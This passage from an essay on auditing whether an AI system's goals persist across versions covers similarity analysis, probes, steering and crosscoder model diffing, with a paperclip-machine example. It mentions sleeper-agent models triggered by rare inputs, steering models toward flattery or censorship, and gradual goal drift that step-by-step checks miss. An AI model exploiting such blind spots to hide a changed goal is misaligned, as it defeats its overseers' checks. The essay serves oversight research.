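Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, using measurements of the light each sample reflected. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species, and trained five networks on each encoding. Each network gave 196,251 distances, one for each pair of samples. The correlations between these distances were above 0.87 for networks trained on the same encoding, and above 0.8 for networks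 trained on different encodings for three of the four. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units (the units between input and output) had an average correlation of 0.934 when they shared an encoding.

The results across encodings are less impressive than they look, because the three encodings that produced matching networks were already alike. Two of them had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other and about 0.6 with the third. The fourth encoding mostly numbered the samples in order. In the second experiment, networks trained on a variation of this encoding had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks trained on the light measurements, though both had the same five categories to learn. Laakso and Cottrell think the shorter training was the most likely reason. A low correlation therefore does not prove that two versions of a system sort objects differently.

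Townsend extended the method to a wider range of networks and got mixed results. Networks that categorised colours developed consistent structures, which also matched how people relate colours. Networks that recognised faces could differ in which faces they placed close together, and their arrangements did not always match people's judgements of which faces are alike. This may be because colours have a natural order, while a network can tell a few strangers' faces apart in many equally good ways.

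Fodor and Lepore rejected Churchland's appeal to the colour experiments because the dimensions of an activation space are neurons, while those of a concept space are properties. Suppose one thinker classifies rocks only by hardness, colour and weight, and a second agrees about all three but also believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that their concepts of a rock are similar, even though the second thinker's space contains all of the first's.

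Laakso and Cottrell's method handles this case better than Fodor and Lepore's reply suggests. The second thinker would presumably place rocks closer to animals than the first does, so the distances would differ and the correlation would fall. The samples would have to include some animals, but an auditor can choose samples with such differences in mind.

Fodor and Lepore still seem to be right that similar structure is not the same as similar content. The experimenter has to connect the points to the world by labelling each with the colour sample that produced it, because the distances alone don't. The distances also don't show whether a system favours or opposes an outcome, which is crucial for goals. If version A's network represents usable clips, flimsy clips and no clips by the values 10, 4 and 0, the distances between them are 6, 4 and 10. If version B represents them by −10, −4 and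 0, the distances are the same. The correlation between the two sets of distances would be 1, although version A's goal is to have clips and version B's is to get rid of them.

Laakso and Cottrell are therefore right that networks with different dimensions can be compared, but, as Fodor and Lepore argue, such a comparison doesn't establish that their representations mean the same thing. An auditor is in a better position than a philosopher comparing two strangers' minds, because the auditor can show both versions of the system the same box of clips. The method can then show whether the two versions group the clips in the same way, but the auditor needs other evidence of which group each version is trying to produce.

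### Similarity scores and probes

Neuroscientists had a similar problem comparing brains with computer models. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe how hard it is to decide which unit in a model corresponds to which channel of brain data. Their method, usually called RSA, avoids this by comparing tables of distances, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, a related measure called centred kernel alignment has become the standard in machine learning, but the field is "hopelessly replete with competing methods". An auditor should choose a measure before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily pick the one that makes version B look most like version A.

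High scores can also mislead researchers about the mechanisms inside complex systems, as Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show for RSA. In the factory, version A might recognise clips by their shape and version B by the glint of the wire. If every shiny object in the test photographs is also clip-shaped, the two tables of distances could match closely. Photographs of dull plastic clips and shiny nails would separate the two mechanisms. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) raises general questions about this area of research, including whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour.

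A linear probe is a narrower test. To build one, the auditor might collect a network's activations for a thousand photographs of clips, each labeled "usable" or "flimsy", and then look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for usable clips and low for flimsy ones. The weights define a direction in activation space. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that a linear decoder of this kind shows a single projection of the network's geometry, while the full table of distances, once corrected for noise, captures what any such decoder could find.

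Fodor and Lepore's objection also applies when the auditor moves from one network to another. A probe trained on version A will work on version B only if the axes still have roughly the same functions. Training a new probe on version B avoids this problem, but success then shows only that version B's activations contain information about which clips are usable. The network might not use that information. Researchers often check this by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the activations while the network runs and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. If adding the "usable" direction to version B's activations makes it keep clips that it would otherwise reject, the direction has some influence on its decisions.

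### Features shared between two models

A probe can find only what the auditor thought to look for. Researchers have therefore developed "model diffing" methods, which look for differences between two models without the auditor having to specify them in advance. These methods could help with a system that behaves well until a rare trigger appears. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, report that earlier work used model diffing to study the mechanisms inside "sleeper agent" models, and that Anthropic used it to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested grew during training.

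A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the activations of two models as they process the same text. Leaving out a constant term, it describes them as follows:

version A's activations ≈ f₁ × a₁ + f₂ × a₂ + …

version B's activations ≈ f₁ × b₁ + f₂ × b₂ + …

Each f measures how strongly a feature is present in the text, and only a few are above zero at a time. The first feature has direction a₁ in version A and b₁ in version B. If b₁ has almost no length, the crosscoder can describe version B without that feature, so researchers take it to be specific to version A.

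The crosscoder matches dimensions without first deciding what they mean, which Fodor and Lepore thought impossible for meanings. It counts the two directions as one feature because they help to describe both models on the same occasions. But it assumes this match rather than discovering it, since f₁ has the same value for both models by definition. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which the feature is strong and labels it. The label is a judgement about content, so the frog's problem applies to it. A feature labelled "paperclip" might respond to paperclips, to pictures of them or to any bent wire.

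Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that crosscoders can also report differences that do not exist. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the version trained for conversation. The original kind of crosscoder has a penalty that pushes the lengths of directions towards zero, and this can go wrong in two ways:

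- Complete shrinkage: the base model has the feature in a weaker form, but the penalty reduces its direction to nothing.
- Latent decoupling: the base model has the feature, but the crosscoder describes it there by a different combination of features. In the factory, it might find a "paperclip" feature only in version B because it had described version A's clips by "wire" and "holds paper".

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature could also explain the base model's activations. The original crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to belong only to the conversational model, but most of them also explained the base model's activations. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text largely avoided both errors. An auditor who relied on the original crosscoder could have reported hundreds of changes that never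 happened.

They also checked whether the new features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the conversational model, and measured how far its predictions were from normal. Adding all the features removed 59 per cent of this gap (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) over whole responses, and 78 per cent near the start of a response. With the better crosscoder, the ranking picked out features that affect behaviour. Of the 3,176 most specific features, the higher-ranked half removed 50 per cent of the early gap and the lower-ranked half removed 6 per cent.

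Over whole responses, the part of the difference that the crosscoder's features missed carried at least as much information about the conversational model's behaviour as the part they captured. A changed goal could be in the part they missed, so finding no sign of one among the features is weak evidence that the goal is unchanged.

The method also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, which makes it harder to tell refinement from replacement. If version B has a feature for sturdy clips, it may be version A's "clip" feature responding to a narrower range of inputs, or a different feature that replaced it. Versions saved at intermediate stages would help, because the auditor could see whether the old feature gradually narrowed or a second one developed alongside it.

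Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the method to models with different architectures, which matters if version B is a new network and not an edited copy. They point out that ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because a shared feature helps to describe both models. Their version reserves some features for each model alone. They tested it on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It found more of these 102 than the ordinary method did, especially when the crosscoder had too few features to cover every concept, but it usually produced more false alarms. They think the extra detections justify the false alarms in safety work. This is probably true for a first search, as long as the auditor then tests each suspicious feature.

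They then compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. They found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering Qwen with its feature switched censorship of sensitive topics on and off. Strengthening Llama's feature produced claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no effect they could interpret, so there is less reason to think this feature controls Llama's ordinary answers.

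They also tested whether they could use the shared features to transfer a direction from one model to the other. They started with a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, which they had found without the crosscoder. They picked the shared features closest to it in Llama, then took a weighted average of the matching directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with the result made it flatter users in a very similar way. This is the nearest thing so far to translating part of a goal from version A into a differently built version B. But flattery is a habit of response, and neither study tried to show that a direction carries a final goal. That would require showing that the direction guides many kinds of choices, and that it continues to do so when the outcome no longer serves any further purpose.

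In the factory, an auditor could look for one direction that tracks the counter and another that tracks clips in the bin, then suppress each separately. If suppressing the counter direction leaves production unchanged but suppressing the clip direction stops it, the machine's goal is more likely to be clips. The network might have a second mechanism that takes over when the first fails, so the auditor should also try suppressing both directions at once.

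### How small turns add up

When version B is a fine-tuned copy of version A, the auditor can compare directions more simply, by the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Treating a goal as one direction is a simplification, but it shows how gradual change can escape notice.

Suppose each update leaves the goal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the one before. That sounds like almost no change, but it is a turn of about 11.5 degrees. The total effect depends on whether the turns go the same way:

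| Updates | Total turn if all go the same way | Cosine with version 1 | Average cosine with version 1 if each turn is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5° | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 23.0° | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 45.9° | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 91.8° | −0.03 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 183.7° | −1.00 | 0.72 |

After eight turns the same way, the direction is roughly perpendicular to the original, and after sixteen it is almost the reverse. Random turns partly cancel, so the last column falls much more slowly (each figure is 0.98 raised to the number of updates). If the updates share a cause, such as a reward that is always slightly higher for cheap clips, an auditor should expect results closer to the middle columns.

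Comparing each version only with the previous one would give a cosine of 0.98 at every step and never raise an alarm. If the direction also had to keep a cosine of at least 0.9 with version 1, the rule would allow two such turns and stop the third, which lowers the cosine to 0.82. The same remedy applies to any long chain of versions, but here the auditor can calculate in advance how much drift the rule allows.

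Even a single turn in the direction that represents its goal can lead a maximiser to make useless products. Suppose a paperclip machine scores each product by two features, how well it holds paper and how shiny it is. Version A's direction is (1, 0), so it ignores shininess, while version B's is (0.98, 0.2). A sturdy, dull clip with features (5, 0) scores 5 in version A and 4.9 in version B. A useless but very shiny clip with features (0, 30) scores 0 in version A and 6 in version B. Version B would therefore make the useless clips if it could make them shiny enough. Evaluators need to test the extreme products that the new direction favours, as well as limit the angle between the two directions.

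The cosine can also be misleadingly low or high, because it assumes that each axis still represents the same thing. If an engineer swaps two units along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but a direction that lay along the first unit's axis now lies along the second's, so the cosine between the old and new directions is 0. Conversely, if the earlier layers change so that flimsy clips now activate an unchanged goal direction, the cosine is 1 even though the machine pursues something else.

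Large rearrangements are less likely in ordinary fine-tuning, since Minder and colleagues cite several findings that fine-tuned models stay close to their base models. An auditor who suspects one can fit a map between the two versions' activations on the same inputs, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did in one of their checks, and apply it to the old direction before measuring the angle. The map should run directly from version 1 to the latest version, because a chain of eight maps could accumulate errors.

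### How far the analogy with human concepts goes

Some parts of the matching model have clear counterparts in a network. A feature has something like a role, which consists of the inputs that activate it, the other features it affects and the outputs that change when someone strengthens or weakens it. Researchers can measure much of this, whereas philosophers usually have to imagine what a thinker would infer. The strictest test of whether two roles are the same is no more useful here than it was for human concepts. Reference has a weaker counterpart. An auditor can record which physical clips activate a feature, but what the feature is about may also depend on the network's surroundings, as in Twin Earth.

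The relational model's requirement of descent also has a counterpart here, since a fine-tuned copy inherits weights from the original. A network trained from scratch inherits none, even if its features match. Llama and Qwen, for example, were built separately but share some features. A defender of the relational model could reply that both learned from human writing, so their features may still be linked through a common human tradition. That reply is plausible for the words the models use, but less convincing for a goal that developed in one factory.

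A person's own sense of staying on topic is central to Schroeter and Schroeter's account, and nobody has yet established that networks have a counterpart to it. A network might still be disposed to combine two facts about clips directly. Researchers could look for this disposition within a single run, for instance by checking whether both facts activate the same feature. But version A and version B never take part in the same run, so this check would not show that version B's thoughts continue version A's. If version B outputs the statement that it has always meant the same thing by "paperclip", training may have produced that statement whether or not it is true.

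A community that corrects usage is also missing, or at least incomplete. Bert's word "arthritis" keeps its ordinary meaning partly because he would accept correction from a doctor. People correct language models during training, and owners can correct them afterwards, but it is less clear that a model treats a correction as showing what its word meant all along rather than as a new instruction. Minder and colleagues found a feature in the conversational Gemma model that activates when a user states something false, but detecting a user's mistake is different from the model accepting that it was itself mistaken.

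The owner could test this by telling version B that flimsy clips have never counted. If version B treats this as a correction, it should stop making them and also lower its past production figures, because those clips were errors. If it treats this as a new order, it would change only its future production. If the auditor also saw the old "clip" feature narrow during later training, with no separate rule against flimsy clips appearing, that would be some evidence that version B accepts correction in something like the way Bert does.
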